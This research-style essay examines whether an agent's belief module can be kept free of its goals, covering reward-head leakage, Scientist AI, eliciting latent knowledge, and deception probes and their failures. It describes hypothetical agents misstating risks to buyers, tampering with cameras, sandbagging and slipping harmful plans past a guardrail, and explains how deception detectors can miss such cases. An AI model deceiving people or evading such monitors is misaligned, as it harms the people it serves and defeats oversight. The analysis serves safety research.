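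If an agent has goals, training its belief module on long-range prediction could also lead the module to encode intended actions, even behind a perfect stop-gradient. What the agent will see in 30 steps depends on where it goes, so knowing its plans helps the module predict those images. Guo and colleagues' networks had no plans to learn because the agent moved randomly. Giving the predictor the future actions removes most of the incentive to encode plans, because the belief no longer has to help guess them.

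Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, used action-conditioned prediction in agents that learned tasks. They first tested it without reinforcement learning, on recordings from a simulated city. A decoder could use the belief to draw a map that included buildings no longer in view, and predicting further ahead improved the maps, up to a point. In their task-learning agents, the predictive loss greatly reduced the experience needed to learn navigation and block-building.

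Those agents were not shielded, however, because the policy's gradients also reached the belief network. Gregor and colleagues found that training the belief together with the agent made a map harder to form or harder to decode. They suggest that the cause may be the policy gradients, the changing policy, or a changing code that the decoder couldn't keep up with. Training on the same recordings with and without a stop-gradient would isolate the effect of the policy gradients.

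### DreamerV3 and its reward head

DreamerV3, the agent to which Mete and colleagues added optimism, separates the modules further. Its world model, which has a recurrent state h and a sampled state z, learns to reconstruct observations and to predict its own next state and the reward. The actor and critic learn from trajectories generated by the world model, and in the original 2023 design their gradients don't update the world model. The unmodified agent played Atari games well in Mete and colleagues' comparison, so a world model can be useful without gradients from the actor and critic.

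Reward still reaches the world model through the reward head, the part that predicts reward from the state. Vakalis measured how strongly a prediction target such as reward can shape z in a DreamerV3-style model. The images contained four slowly changing quantities and a visually prominent distractor. The table shows how much of the variance a linear probe on z could explain after the model was trained with different targets.

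| Target for the head | What the probe had to recover | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of the four quantities | All four quantities | 10% |
| One combination of the four quantities | That combination | 49% |
| All four quantities | All four quantities | 77% |
| The distractor | The distractor | 87% |

This is selection, because the target influences which facts z represents. A reward head's loss penalises wrong forecasts of reward, so it creates no obvious pressure to exaggerate those facts. The return-weighted world models of Eysenbach and colleagues differ because their objective favours optimistic transitions.

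The effect depends on what else the model learns from and on where the head is attached. When all four quantities were directly visible in every observation, the model learned to represent them from reconstruction alone, and adding a value target made no difference. In the experiments with the distractor, Vakalis had to restrict the head to z, because a head that also received h made its predictions from h and left z unchanged. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that the same restriction can reduce performance. On LunarLander, one restricted agent learned slowly and never reached the best return of its unrestricted counterpart. The test used one random seed on two graphics cards, so it is weak evidence of how much the restriction reduces performance.

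Designers could put another stop-gradient in front of the reward head, so that the head would have to predict reward from whatever the state already contained. They should also check for a value head. Vakalis says current world models commonly learn from both reward and value heads, so designers can't tell which gradients shape a system's state just from its resemblance to DreamerV3.

### Changing only the gradient path

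A clean test of shielding would train the same agent with and without the decision module's gradient reaching the belief model, and keep everything else equal. Freezing Agent-BRACE's belief model lowered success by more than 20 points, but this isn't a clean test because freezing stopped all of that model's learning.

Recent robotics work comes closer. *TurboWAM* (2026) varies how the gradient from a robot's action error trains its world model, and finds that adjusting this gradient, partly layer by layer, leads to more successful actions than passing it on unchanged. Another variant blocks the gradient from errors in continuous actions but trains the world model on discrete versions of the actions, so the world model is only partly shielded from action information.

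The comparison in *Forward Dynamics Models* is better controlled, although it blocks the opposite path, from predictions of the future into action features. It measures success on five robot tasks with and without the stop-gradient, keeping the initial weights, data, losses and number of training steps the same. *StarWM* (2026) instead varies the gradients that train a world model's attention, which weights different regions of the image. When reconstruction error reached the attention weights, it pulled attention towards the background, which dominated the image. This shows that a loss meant to improve accuracy can draw a model away from the facts its task requires.

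These studies don't settle whether reward gradients distort beliefs, because they vary other gradients and measure task success or attention. Researchers could test this by training two copies of Zhang and colleagues' navigation agent on the same recordings, with a stop-gradient in only one, and comparing each copy's beliefs with the Kalman filter's.

### When the policy chooses the data

A delivery robot works in a building with two corridors. The north corridor is blocked on 20% of days and the south on 80%. The robot's belief model forecasts blockages and learns only from what the robot sees, with no reward gradient and no reward head. Over 100 days, the policy sends the robot to the corridor with parcels 98 times and to the other twice.

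Suppose that when the parcels are in the north, the robot finds the north corridor blocked on 20 of 98 visits and the south corridor blocked on one of two. When the parcels are in the south, it finds the south corridor blocked on 78 of 98 visits and the north corridor blocked on one of two. The table compares a model that estimates each corridor's blockage frequency separately, starting from a uniform prior, with a cruder model that learns a single frequency for the whole building.

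| Belief model and location of parcels | Forecast for north (true chance 20%) | Forecast for south (true chance 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, parcels north | 21% | 50% |
| Separate estimates, parcels south | 50% | 79% |
| Single estimate, parcels north | 21% | 21% |
| Single estimate, parcels south | 79% | 79% |

Both models are accurate only where the robot finds its reward. Bayes' rule gives 50% after two visits with one blockage, so the 50% forecasts aren't leakage, but they are of little use to an overseer who wants to know about the corridor the robot avoids. With the single estimate, moving the parcels changes the forecast for the north corridor from 21% to 79%, although reward never affects the model's weights directly. This is distortion, and it arises because the robot's goal determines which data it collects and the model is too simple for the building. A neural network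 can distinguish the corridors, but it may generalise from the familiar one to the unfamiliar one, much as MuZero's model was least accurate about policies unlike the one that collected its data.

Reward-free world models avoid this by exploring before they have a task. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, analyse an agent that learns a world model without reward, receives a reward function afterwards, and plans inside the model. They compare the return of the resulting policy with that of the best possible policy. For any reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

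4γ / (1 − γ)² × E

where γ is the discount and E is the model's average error under an exploration policy that seeks out its mistakes. The error at each step is the largest difference between the real and modelled probabilities of any event. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 360 and the highest possible return is 10. An average error of 0.001 then limits the loss to 0.36, but an error of 0.03 gives a bound of 10.8, which guarantees nothing. The result also assumes that the model encodes the agent's history adequately and that the agent can find the best policy within the model.

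A more detailed version of the bound requires the model to be accurate only where the truly best policy and the policy chosen from the model would go, which explains why a reward-seeking agent can do well with a model that is wrong elsewhere. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm isn't given the reward in advance, so it collects more data from environments where it estimates the model's errors to be largest. On simulated control tasks with image observations, it produced more robust policies than several other methods. This approach helps oversight because a task cannot influence data collected before anyone has chosen that task. However, the agent uses data and capacity on things its eventual task may not need.

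### Training on many random goals

Designers can also vary the agent's goal during training so that no single goal determines what it learns. If the parcels were in each corridor on half of the days, the robot would visit each corridor 50 times. With typical results, the separate estimates would be 21% and 79%, both close to the truth. The single estimate would still be 50% for each corridor. Varying the goal can therefore correct the data, but it can't correct a model that is too simple.

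Vakalis provides the closest evidence on whether more goals make a model represent more facts. In the setting with four hidden quantities and a distractor, Vakalis trained the value head on one to four targets, which were independent combinations of the quantities. Averaged over three training runs, the number of quantities that passed the probe's threshold matched the number of targets. The variance explained for all four quantities together rose from 11% with one target to 27% with two, 47% with three and 55% with four. In a related test with a separate prediction head, putting more weight on a single target did not lead the model to represent a second quantity.

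The number of goals therefore matters less than how much they differ. Ten delivery goals that award from 1 to 10 points per parcel add almost nothing to one goal, because their values are all proportional. Vakalis used fixed linear targets that the model predicted together, whereas goal randomisation would give an agent a different goal in each episode. The probes tested whether z retained the quantities, but didn't test whether a fixed readout would give correct probabilities. As argued earlier, a decision module that learns alongside the beliefs can undo the same recoding for every goal.

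Randomising goals also doesn't remove biases caused by features that all the goals share. If every goal penalises delay, as in the navigation task, a bias caused by impatience can persist however much the targets vary. Variety may also work best alongside a predictive loss. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) argues for adding predictive coding to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains across many related tasks. Randomising goals is a good way to collect broader data for a shielded belief module, but it is a poor substitute for shielding the module from the reward signal.

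### Selecting versions by return

Designers often train several versions of an agent and keep the one that earns the most reward. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used reward rate to choose which saved weights to test. If the umbrella agent's threshold is stuck at 50%, a version that overstates the chance of rain can earn more reward than an accurate one, and designers who select by reward will then keep the false belief. A stop-gradient can't prevent this, because the selection happens outside training.

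A single choice among 16 versions conveys at most 4 bits of information, far less than training on reward can. But designers make many such choices, including which sensors to keep, how large to make the belief module and how long to train it. If they remove a sensor because doing so doesn't reduce the return, then what the agent can know depends on its goal. Choosing versions by their accuracy on held-out observations avoids this dependence, provided the observations cover more than the places where the agent earns reward.

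### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply the idea of shielding to a whole AI system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. A world model would generate causal theories from observations, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. The inference machine would keep no memory between questions.

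The proposal treats dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act on the world and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, restrict its actions to giving probabilities and remove the goals. By the paper's test for a goal, a classifier trained on likelihood has no preference among outcomes, but artificially doubling the weight of one class introduces a preference. This test fits the rescaling argument well, because it implies that the umbrella agent that triples the odds of rain has a goal inside its belief module.

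Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal into a formal argument about one component, the Predictor. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset, which distinguishes facts from claims about them. If a builder writes that a bridge is safe, the dataset records only that the builder wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge is safe. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the builder, who may have reasons to mislead.

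Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on later outcomes and choosing among saved versions by their downstream results. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of publishing its own forecast. Any planning happens in separate code that people can audit. A guardrail withholds an answer when the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

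The case for safety depends on how hard it would be to cause serious harm by accident. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions in a coordinated way, while nothing in training rewards it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues express this as a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. This argument is better than an appeal to good intentions because it identifies which quantities would have to be small. Accuracy and safety also support each other, since a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could not slant its answers.

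But the bound is only as good as the estimates of C and R, which nobody has measured for a real system. A hundred independent errors in the same direction would be very unlikely, but a single goal that arose inside the network could cause all of them, and the relevant probability is then that of the goal arising. Bengio and colleagues argue that such networks are still rare at every level of loss and that training does not directly favour them. This is plausible but unproven. LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments to test them.

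Critics also doubt that removing goals from training removes them from the system. In a LessWrong comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D argues that a powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could result wherever its world model differs from reality. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in theory and in practice, and that even a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

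Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are another difficulty. Suppose publishing a 90% chance of a bank run would cause one, while publishing 5% would prevent it. Both forecasts would be about right, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues have the surrounding code choose, using explicit criteria. The published number then depends on someone's values, but the Predictor's estimates of what would follow each announcement don't have to.

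Goals can still influence the Predictor through its data. The dataset is fixed during a training run, but the next run's dataset can include later observations. If people or agents act on the Predictor's answers between runs, their goals determine what they observe and record. The argument assumes that the dataset and the prior are neutral, and it measures safety relative to the posterior they produce. Even a perfect Predictor could therefore fail to recognise a hazard that is missing from the data.

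Demand for agents is a practical obstacle. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio acknowledges that people want and are building agents with goals, and says a non-agentic predictor could improve the guardrails around them in the short term. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The 2026 argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor or hostile queries, and both matter for a guardrail. If the Predictor wrongly approved 1% of harmful plans, and its errors were independent, an agent that could submit 100 variants of a harmful plan would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The agent's goal would then determine which of the Predictor's errors had consequences, even if the Predictor itself had no goals.

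## Consequences for reading beliefs, detecting deception and eliciting knowledge

An agent's overseers could use its belief module to find out what it believes, to catch it saying things it believes to be false, or to learn facts they can't check themselves. Selection, distortion and extra encoding affect each use differently.

### Reading what an agent believes

Suppose a car dealer uses an agent to inspect second-hand cars. Its belief module estimates the chance that a car's gearbox will fail within a year, and its decision module chooses whether to offer the buyer a warranty. The dealer's manager reads the estimates.

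Selection leaves gaps in what the manager can learn. If the agent's reward never depended on rust, its belief module may not represent rust. A list of labelled outputs makes such a gap obvious, but a probe can hide it, because a probe returns a number for every car. If 15% of cars are rusty and the module contains no information about rust, a well-fitted probe will return about 15% for each car. The manager could mistake this for the agent's belief about that particular car. The manager could detect the gap by checking whether the probe predicts rust better than a constant guess of 15%.

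Distortion is worse than extra encoding because the manager gets a wrong number that looks like any other. With extra encoding, the number is still correct, but it no longer explains what the agent does. If two cars both have a reading of 10% and the agent offers a warranty on only one, the reason may be in details that the readout discards. This matters to a manager who wants to predict the agent, but not to one who only wants to know about gearboxes.

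### When a false statement looks sincere

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. If an agent has a separate belief module, the simplest detector compares the agent's statements with the module's outputs and flags any difference.

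Suppose the evidence about a car supports a 40% chance of gearbox failure, but the agent tells the buyer 10%. If the belief module is accurate, the detector finds a gap of 30 percentage points. Now suppose the designers, hoping to keep the agent honest, build one whose statements repeat the belief module's output. Buyers are more willing to buy when the stated risk is low, so joint training that rewards sales pushes the module's risk estimate down.

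| | Accurate belief module | Distorted belief module |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 40% | 40% |
| Belief module's output | 40% | 10% |
| Statement to the buyer | 10% | 10% |
| Gap between output and statement | 30 points | 0 |
| Warranty offered? | No | No |

The last row shows that the distortion doesn't have to affect the agent's other decisions. A warranty sells for 300 and a repair costs the dealer 1,000, so the dealer should offer a warranty only if the chance of failure is below 30%. The distorted module divides the odds of failure by six, which turns 40% into 10% and the 30% threshold into about 6.7%. If the decision module has learned the new threshold, the agent will tell the buyer that the gearbox is very likely fine but still refuse to sell a warranty, because 10% is above 6.7%.

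Here the detector correctly finds that the statement matches the output, but it still fails because the output differs from the estimate that the agent's other decisions reflect. Distortion can also cause false alarms. If caution lowers the output of the charger robot's belief module to 0.6 and the robot correctly reports a probability of 0.8, the detector will treat a true statement as a lie.

Selection makes deception hard to detect in a different way. An agent that doesn't represent rust can say "no rust" without contradicting anything in its belief module. With extra encoding, every stated probability could be correct while hidden details encode a plan to mention the gearbox only after the buyer has signed. Comparing statements with beliefs can't detect this, because the agent deceives the buyer without saying anything false.

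### Eliciting knowledge that people can't check

The knowledge-elicitation problem comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short entry on the problem, describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may have information about the tampering that doesn't appear on camera, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

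The obvious method is to train a readout on questions whose answers people can check, but this may not distinguish a readout that reports what the model believes from one that reports what a person would conclude. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, and in all of them a person watching the cameras would reach the right conclusion. Both readouts will get every case right. If the agent later makes the camera footage misleading in 50 cases, the first readout can still be right in all 50, while the second will be wrong in all 50. More training cases of the same kind would not help, because the two readouts agree on all of them.

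Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, which marks some variables as decisions or rewards and shows which variables affect which others. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable being asked about, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. An evaluator rewards the answer that matches its own best guess. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator considers correct is an evaluation simulator, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a human simulator.

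They prove two theorems about agents that earn the highest possible reward in every situation covered by training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer who checks code might always miss a certain bug, which appears in 5% of samples. An honest agent that recognises the bug loses reward on those samples, while a simulator earns full reward. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, honest agents and simulators earn the same reward. A training strategy that does not favour any of several equally capable agents may then produce either.

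Like the rescaling argument, the second theorem shows that a bad result is possible but not how likely it is. It applies to training strategies that judge an agent only by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues count the architecture as part of a training strategy, so a design that favours honest agents for reasons other than their behaviour could fall outside the theorem. They don't propose such a design, and they note that their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

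A belief module is one way to add such a preference, and it gives people more to rely on than the agent's answers alone. Investigators know where to look, and designers can score the module's outputs against facts that later become known. An enforced boundary can limit what the module receives about the agent's aims.

Even with a perfect belief module and no leakage, a readout could pick out the wrong fact. The exact posterior covers whether someone has tampered with the cameras, but it also covers what a person will conclude from the cameras, because that is a fact about the world too. Giving the module an output labelled "tampering" and training it on human labels doesn't fix this. If people mislabel the cases that fool them, the output will learn to predict their mistakes.

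Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables. A belief module with a fixed list of facts makes this true for the listed facts, as long as training preserves their meanings. The list doesn't help with a hazard that nobody thought to include.

Leakage adds further difficulties. If an agent is rewarded for scenes that look good on camera, selection might leave it with no representation of events off camera, and so nothing about them to elicit. Distortion could make a readout right on the questions investigators can check and wrong on others where the agent's goal matters more. Extra encoding can be useful, because a module may contain knowledge that its labelled outputs omit, which is also the basis of the case for benign leakage. But to use this knowledge, investigators need a readout for the unlabelled part, and they have to choose it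 using questions they can check.

### What would count as a belief in a language model

Most of the experimental evidence on these uses comes from ordinary language models, which have no module reserved for beliefs. An investigator who finds a promising pattern in a model's activations first has to show that it works like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a pattern can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

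- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the readings roughly follow the rules of logic and probability, and don't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model uses the pattern to produce its output, in the way a belief should be used.

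Accuracy alone is a weak test of a probe. Earlier probes identified true statements well in datasets of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", which included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original data. Other properties could coincide with truth in the same way, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

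The criteria are useful, but the car agent shows that a distorted module could satisfy most of them. Its output is coherent, since it assigns a 10% chance to failure and a 90% chance to no failure. An accuracy test would expose the error if it included cars that someone later inspected. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accuracy tests need settled, unambiguous facts, and such facts, like the capital of France, are often unrelated to the agent's goal. A decoder could therefore be accurate and uniform across many neutral subjects and still give a distorted reading of the gearbox.

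Researchers can test whether a model uses a pattern by changing it and watching what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend the newspaper, this is evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. Lowering the belief module's output from 10% to 5% would make the car agent offer the warranty. That would show that the decision module uses the number, but not that it treats 10% as a 10% probability.

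A stricter test of use requires knowing the agent's goals. Having more true beliefs should help both a model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive, but the two will give very different answers. Economists face the same problem when they infer beliefs from choices. Herrmann and Levinstein add that people are usually induced to reveal their beliefs by being paid for accurate forecasts, which has no clear equivalent for a language model.

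### Deception probes

A deception probe is a classifier that learns to tell deceptive from honest responses directly from a model's activations, without comparing the model's statements with its beliefs. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). A reproduction of their method, described in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), applies a linear classifier to activations after layer 22 of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. It evaluates the role-play data using activations from every word or part of a word in the response.

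Deception probes can score almost perfectly on a single kind of data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe on a model with 1 billion weights had an accuracy of 98.3% and an AUROC of 0.999, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of scoring a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Guessing would give 50%. Even this accuracy could be too low for routine monitoring. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive and the probe misjudged 1.7% of each kind, it would flag about 98 deceptive and 1,700 honest responses in every 100,000, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

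Detecting kinds of deception that a probe wasn't trained on is harder. *Rift* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Different model families store information in different forms, so *Rift* describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference examples. A probe trained on these descriptions from Qwen models also detected deception in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and the signal carried over between languages too. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so for the language tests *Rift* added neutral words to the honest prompts, raising their average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens (words or parts of words). This makes it less likely that the probe was just responding to prompt length.

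*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail to transfer between the different types of lie in the Liars' Bench collection. They have particular trouble when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Overseers most need access to beliefs in these cases, because a careful reader could often catch the other lies.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for particular kinds of deception. It trains probes for the language model Gemma 2 9B on simple true and false statements and tests them on ten datasets of more complicated deception. For some comparisons, it runs every probe on a dataset and reports the best one. This shows what a well-chosen probe could achieve, but an overseer would have to choose the probe without knowing which responses were deceptive.

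When a probe fails on new data, the relevant information may have disappeared, or the model may now store it differently. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) can distinguish these cases. It trains one probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and applies it to insider trading and sandbagging. It trains another on the new data, but lets it use only the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play activations. If the retrained probe succeeds where the transferred one fails, the information is still there but has to be read with a different formula. An overseer without labels couldn't do this retraining, just as it couldn't refit the navigation agents' decoders.

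Many of these probes also learn something narrower than their name suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts, and notes that some "deception" probes are effectively lie detectors because of their training data. The probe with the largest training set (129,776 responses) reads activations from the model's reply to a question about whether its previous answer was a lie.

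### Why the labels are hard to trust

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking and that collecting them is the main obstacle to progress. Their criticism applies to several of the datasets above.

In the insider-trading test, for example, researchers tell a model that it is a trading bot called Alpha. It receives a confidential tip, and if it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A false answer may be strategic deception, or the model may be treating the scenario as fiction and playing its assigned part without trying to deceive anyone.

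In other cases the model may actually believe what it says. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, in scenarios from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, a request to stop role-playing almost always led Gemini to identify itself correctly. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself. If so, a detector that classifies "I am Qwen" as honest is right, but a researcher who labels the statement a lie will count the detector's answer as an error.

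In another test they examined, a user asks a question about viruses and says the correct answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this. The wrong answer may instead have been a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to reply with a single letter.

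Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking only for statements the model knows are false, whatever its motive. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. Labels based on written reasoning are convincing when a model states its intention to deceive, but they miss deception that it doesn't write down. Training a false belief into a model doesn't settle what it believes either, because researchers still have to check whether the training worked. Smith and colleagues don't regard the problem as hopeless, and they recommend studying agents in realistic environments, where their actions can contradict what they say.

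Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so anyone who knows two of the three can often predict the third. Observers of animals can assume drives such as hunger and fear, and infer beliefs from behaviour. The deeper difficulty with language models is that observers are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. Many combinations of the two therefore fit the same behaviour, which is the rescaling problem in practice.

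### How far the language-model results transfer

Labelling would be much easier for a two-module agent in a simulator. Researchers would know the reward and could compute the exact posterior, so they could label a statement as true or false, and as justified or unjustified by the evidence, without guessing how the agent interpreted its prompt. They would still need to decide how to label cases where the belief module outputs 10% but the decision module acts as if the probability were 40%.

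The failures of probes on language models transfer less well to agents with a separate belief module. A language model's activations mix beliefs with plans, style and the role it is playing, so a probe that confuses role-play with deception may have a problem that a separate belief module would avoid. The successes also transfer poorly, because they depend on a recognisable trace of deception. The distorted car agent might leave none, since its statement matches its belief module's output and nothing in the agent needs to represent the sale as a lie.

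Comparing an agent's statements with its beliefs has a clear advantage over using a deception probe, because it needs only an accurate reading of the relevant belief. Smith and colleagues point out that a deception probe can generalise only if some consistent internal mechanism accompanies deception. They give the analogy of a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attacking move because its search finds it, without having any internal feature for that kind of move. Deception could arise in a similar way.

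Censored models are a useful intermediate case. The study of secret knowledge uses Chinese language models that withhold or misstate facts the researchers know, which gives some independent check on the answers. It tests ten pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and every layer of the models to find the best configuration for its probes. This setting is more natural than training a model to keep a secret. However, a model that withholds a fact may still represent it accurately, so this kind of test measures whether a model conceals its beliefs rather than whether those beliefs are distorted.

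### An observer model with a belief slot

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-free system with explicit belief and desire slots. The system, called a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) bottleneck, observes simulated pedestrians and predicts where they are going. Its belief slot therefore represents what a pedestrian believes, not the system's own view of the world.

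The simulation has 24 destinations in six categories, such as food and study. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and believes that certain destinations are closed, although all of them are open. The observer estimates the preferences from ten earlier walks, and the beliefs from those walks plus five recent ones. For example, someone who often visited a café but has recently stopped going may think it has closed. The destination predictor receives only the two estimates and a summary of the current walk. Training combines the errors in the predicted destination, preferences and beliefs, and uses the simulator's true values as labels.

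Removing the belief slot changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire slot reduced it substantially. The small effect of the belief slot is unsurprising, because pedestrians believed at most five of the 24 places to be closed. But without the slot, nobody can use the observer to predict where a pedestrian would go if they believed the library was closed. Accuracy on ordinary predictions is therefore weak evidence of whether a belief slot is worth keeping for oversight.

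The slot supported such questions only weakly. The table shows what happened when Doering and colleagues edited a slot halfway through a walk.

| Edit | What they measured | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires set to one category | Predicted probability of that category | +34 points | +33 points |
| Actual destination marked as closed | Predicted probability of that destination | −1.5 points | −2.4 points |

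In the simulator, pedestrians never head for a place they believe to be closed, so a fully faithful edit would have reduced the destination's probability to zero. The observer instead relied mostly on the direction of the walk and the pedestrian's preferences. When Doering and colleagues averaged the results for each pedestrian to account for repeated walks, the effect became borderline for familiar pedestrians (p = 0.052) but remained clear for new ones (p = 0.0006).

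They also compared the observer's new prediction with the destination the simulator chose after the same change in belief. The two matched exactly in only 6% to 9% of cases. The simulator's choice was among the observer's top five in about 35% to 37% of cases, which was better than chance. An editable belief slot therefore makes counterfactual predictions possible, but those predictions can still be inaccurate.

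The belief slot also became worse at identifying false beliefs during training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "closed" labels that were right with the share of closed places it found, fell from a peak of 40.4% to 33.3% in the version that Doering and colleagues kept. They attribute this drop to competition with the destination loss. That would fit the earlier account of joint training, and they chose which version to keep by its accuracy on destinations.

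Another comparison casts doubt on this explanation. In a model with the same training labels, the destination predictor bypassed the belief slot, so the destination loss couldn't change the slot's output directly. In a later set of runs, this model's F1 score was 39.9%, compared with 39.2% for the bottleneck model. The control is imperfect because the destination loss still affected the networks that fed the slot, but the similar scores give little sign that the direct path did harm. With more false beliefs in the training data, both models reached about 52%, which suggests that a shortage of examples was a large part of the problem. Training the belief slot alone on the same data would show how much the destination loss matters.

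### Whether leakage defeats, biases or merely complicates a reading

The most pessimistic position is that leakage defeats any attempt to read beliefs separately from goals. The car agent example supports this view. Distortion is most likely in beliefs that the goal creates training pressure to change, and those are often the beliefs an overseer most wants to read. When such a belief is distorted, a detector that compares the agent's statements with its beliefs fails without warning, and nobody will discover the error unless someone can check the fact independently.

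Leakage is a serious objection to trusting a jointly trained belief module whose outputs nobody scores against the facts. The objection does not apply to all belief modules, because designers can train the module separately and selection can leave its readings accurate. The poor performance of language-model probes does not establish the objection either, since those models never had a boundary between beliefs and goals for information to leak across.

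A more optimistic position is that overseers can measure the leakage and correct for it. Suppose the manager keeps records and finds that 40% of cars with a reading of 10% have gearbox failures. The manager can then treat a reading of 10% as 40%. About 370 such cars would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This correction works well for facts with known outcomes, as long as the agent's goal stays the same.

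The correction fails if the distortion varies in ways that the manager doesn't know about. Expensive cars bring larger commissions, so training might distort their estimates more. If half of the cars with a reading of 10% are cheap ones with a true risk of 20%, and the other half are expensive ones with a true risk of 60%, the average true risk is still 40%, but the corrected reading is wrong by 20 points for every car. Changing the commission while keeping the evidence about the car fixed could reveal this, as in the goal-swap tests. But a correction can't restore differences that the module has discarded, and applying it to facts that nobody can check assumes that the module's estimates of them are distorted in the same way. An agent trained against a detector may also learn to avoid detection instead of becoming honest.

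Another response is to interpret beliefs and goals together instead of separately. The case for this is that actions depend on both, so an overseer who understands the whole agent can predict what it will do even if neither part means what its label suggests. If the manager examines the decision module, they will find that it refuses warranties above 6.7%. Knowing that a warranty sells for 300 and a repair costs 1,000, they can work out that the probabilities are too low.

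As with the umbrella agent, that inference depends on knowing the goal independently. Otherwise, the same decisions could be explained equally well by saying that the probabilities are sincere and the agent acts as if a repair cost 4,500. The two explanations predict different decisions only when circumstances change. Suppose repairs become half as expensive and the agent adjusts its decisions accordingly. Its threshold would rise to a reading of 20% if the probabilities are distorted, but only to about 13% if the repair cost is exaggerated. The manager could then tell which explanation is right by watching what the agent does with a car whose reading is 15%.

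A joint reading can therefore be enough to predict familiar decisions, and well-chosen changes can make it more informative. But a buyer who wants to know whether the gearbox will fail needs more, because the chance is 40% under one explanation and 10% under the other.
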